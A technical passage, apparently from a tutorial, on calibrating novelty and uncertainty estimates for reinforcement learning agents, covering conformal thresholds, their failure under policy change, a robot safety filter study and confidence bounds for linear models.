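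This agrees with the theory. For ReLU networks whose features are not redundant in a certain sense, Charpentier and colleagues prove that deep kernel uncertainty returns to its prior level as almost any input grows without limit, and they cite a similar result for evidential networks. But their noise test is close to the case these theorems cover. In the pole task, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so about 79 percent of the noise states have an angle past that limit. A harder test would use states that look ordinary but are missing from the training data.

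Results were more varied for smaller disturbances. When Charpentier and colleagues distorted the observed states, rewards fell and the uncertainty of deep kernel learning and evidential networks consistently rose. Distorted actions were the most difficult for all four methods. One likely reason is that the agent's input includes the state and the chosen action, but not the different force that the motor then applied.

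They also compared agents that chose actions by sampling from their epistemic uncertainty with agents that sampled from their aleatoric uncertainty. With every method that estimates both, agents learned faster using epistemic sampling. This was true even of dropout and ensembles, which detected noise states poorly, so an estimate can be good enough to guide exploration and still be unsuitable for raising an alarm.

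### Counting false alarms

To test for false alarms, the designer adds a source of randomness, lets the agent experience it until there is nothing left to learn, and counts how often the estimate still exceeds the threshold there. The estimate should be low because the agent knows the noise well, unlike in the tests by Charpentier and colleagues, where the noise was new to the agent and the estimate should have been high. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* likewise requires a bonus to fade to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics, since a persistent bonus can bias the final policy.

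The test should include both noise that runs on its own and noise that the agent can switch on, because a method may handle only the first. It also needs an equally familiar place without noise for comparison. If the estimate flags 400 of 1,000 frames at a flickering sign and 10 of 1,000 at a blank wall, the overall rate of 20.5 percent hides the difference between 40 percent at the sign and 1 percent at the wall. The designer should use the same threshold for this test and the test for missed novelty, because raising it reduces false flags but causes the estimate to miss more novelty.

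### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, whatever method produced the estimate. The designer collects familiar situations, keeps them out of training, and computes the estimate for each. With 99 of these estimates and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th smallest estimate.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Suppose the next familiar situation comes from the same source as the other 99. Before anyone looks at the scores, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. For n calibration scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

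$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. An error rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 scores, because with 18 the formula asks for the 19th smallest.

The scores used to set the threshold have to come from situations outside the training set. A fully trained RND predictor has almost no error on its training data, so a threshold based on that data would be close to zero and would flag nearly everything else.

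The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets and over situations. Across calibration sets of 99 scores, the real rate varies around 5 percent with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 9,999 scores, the standard deviation is 0.2 points. The rate can also vary between situations. If 90 percent of a robot's familiar situations are corridors that never trigger an alarm and 10 percent are doorways that trigger one half the time, the overall rate is 5 percent, but the robot is of little use at doorways.

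The guarantee does not limit how much novelty the agent misses. If the estimate were a random number between 0 and 1, calibration would still give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but the agent would miss 95 percent of new situations. If an ensemble's members make the same error in a new situation, their disagreement is low and falls below a calibrated threshold. A designer might start from the number of alarms that a supervisor can handle. For example, 20 alarms in 1,000 decisions gives a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, which requires at least 49 calibration scores. The test on a left-out region then shows how much novelty the estimate misses at that threshold.

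### When the policy changes

The ranking argument fails if the agent starts to encounter different situations. In the corridor example, a new policy that spends 60 percent of its time in doorways raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to 30 percent, even though the estimate and the threshold stay the same.

Optimisation can also turn a low miss rate into a high one. Suppose an agent can choose among many actions, 500 of which are unfamiliar and dangerous, and the threshold catches all but five. On randomly chosen dangerous actions, the miss rate is 1 percent. But if one of those five has the highest predicted value of all the actions that pass the threshold, an agent that maximises predicted value will choose it every time. The designer should therefore test the threshold on both random actions and those the trained policy prefers.

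Further training of the estimate has a similar effect. If all scores fall by half, situations that used to score up to twice the threshold now pass. The designer can recalibrate after each change, but someone has to confirm that the new calibration situations are familiar. Otherwise the procedure raises the threshold until 95 percent of whatever the agent now encounters counts as familiar.

### A calibrated threshold on a robot

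Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, combine an ensemble with a conformal threshold. Their safety filter checks each action that a human operator or a learned policy proposes, and replaces any that would lead to failure. The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short description called a latent state and predicts how that state will change. These predictions can be far too optimistic in unfamiliar situations. In one test, the model predicted that a car entering a danger zone missing from the training data would then be somewhere safe.

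Each network in an ensemble of five or ten also predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. The novelty estimate u is the entropy of the networks' combined distribution minus their average individual entropy. It is zero when all the networks predict the same wide distribution, because the uncertainty is then aleatoric, and high when they predict different outcomes.

The filter treats a transition with u above the threshold ε as a failure. Let ℓ(z) be a learned margin that is negative in known failures, and κ a positive constant. The combined margin and the safety value are, leaving out discounting,

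$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\},\qquad V=\min\{\tilde\ell,\ \max_a V'\},$$

where V′ is the safety value after action a. A negative V means that even the best actions will lead to a known failure or an unfamiliar situation. The filter can therefore intervene several steps before the estimate itself exceeds the threshold.

Successive steps of a trajectory depend on each other, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories. For the simulated tasks, they take the 95th percentile of u within each trajectory and apply the conformal rule to those percentiles. With 100 trajectories, the threshold is the 96th smallest percentile value. For at least 95 percent of new trajectories of the same kind, at least 95 percent of the steps then stay below the threshold. Seo and colleagues didn't use the highest u in each trajectory because noise in the ensemble made the resulting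 threshold so lenient that it missed too much novelty.

A simulated car with known dynamics let them compare the filter with exact answers. The training data contained only safe trajectories. Moving the threshold away from its calibrated value gave the following results:

| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 97% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
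| 0.3 higher | 99% | 44% |

Lowering the threshold added false alarms, while raising it by the same amount left more than half of the unsafe states undetected. The calibrated threshold balanced these two errors well in this case, but the conformal guarantee did not ensure that, because it covers only familiar data.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the outcomes were:

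| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Also variance of the members' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Also u | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The simpler variance measure prevented slightly more failures but left many more tasks unfinished. According to Seo and colleagues, this is because the measure mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

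They also trained a policy with a caution penalty of half the estimate u. It failed in 63 percent of runs, and in 95 percent on a harder version with varied blocks. Adding the filter reduced these rates to 26 and 36 percent. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas the filter blocks the action regardless of its reward. They report only one penalty weight, and a larger one might have done better.

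Researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse on a real robot playing Jenga. With the uncertainty-aware filter, 8 percent failed again, compared with 82 percent for a filter based only on the recorded failures. The calibration set had 30 trajectories and the error rate was 10 percent, so the real rate for new trajectories could easily be 5 or 15 percent.

The benefit depends on gaps in the data. In the car task, both filters were equally accurate once the training data included 500 random trajectories. The guarantee covers only how often the ensemble flags familiar transitions. Seo and colleagues don't claim it bounds the failure rate, and they assume the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. They propose that the robot stop if even the filter's replacement action has a u above the threshold. In their Jenga demonstrations, the robot continued after a small change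 in a block's colour and stopped after a drastic change to the scene.

### The guarantee for linear models

Models that are linear in fixed features have a much stronger guarantee than a calibrated threshold. Suppose the quantity to predict is φᵀθ, where φ is a known list of features and θ an unknown list of weights. With regularisation λ, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero, the novelty estimate has the same form as the standard deviation from exact regression on the last layer:

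$$u(\phi)=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$

The sum runs over all past observations, so Λ records how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and θ has length at most S, then with probability at least 1 − δ the prediction error is at most βu(φ), where

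$$\beta=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac{\det\Lambda}{\det(\lambda I)}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S .$$

The bound holds simultaneously for all inputs and times, even if the agent chooses each new observation based on earlier ones, so it remains valid when the policy changes. It also limits the error of every prediction, so it covers missed novelty as well as false alarms. If rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features, similar bonuses support regret bounds for whole Markov decision processes, and these bounds depend on the number of features rather than the number of states.

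In the earlier last-layer example, with 99 observations of the direction (1, 0) and λ = 1, u is 0.1 for the familiar direction and 1 for the unseen direction (0, 1). For an input halfway between them, with both features equal to 0.71, u is also 0.71. With σ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.3, so the prediction is accurate to within 0.43 in the familiar direction and 4.3 in the unseen one. The second bound is very loose, since the true weights have length at most 1 and the estimated weight in the unseen direction is zero, so the error there can't exceed 1.

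With learned features, feature collapse breaks this guarantee. A new state that the network maps to (1, 0) gets the same error bound as the familiar direction, 0.43, even if its true value is −100. The theorem doesn't apply, because no weights can give different values to two states with the same features.

The program also has to rebuild Λ when the features change during training. If the network swapped the two directions and the program kept the old Λ, it would assign 1 to the familiar states and 0.1 to any new state at (1, 0), so it would both raise false alarms and miss novelty. Rebuilding Λ fixes this but does not separate states that the network has merged.

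The equivalence theorems of Zanger and colleagues (2025, 2026) extend the formula to deep networks in the infinite-width limit, where the tangent kernel provides the fixed features. But they don't show that the true error stays within a fixed multiple of the estimate, which would also require the unknown function to be smooth in the sense the kernel defines.

A designer can check for merged states before relying on an estimate that uses learned features. For each left-out situation with a large prediction error, the program finds the training situation with the most similar features. If their features are nearly identical, neither a higher β nor a recalibrated threshold will help. The designer then has to change the features or give the estimate access to the original observation.
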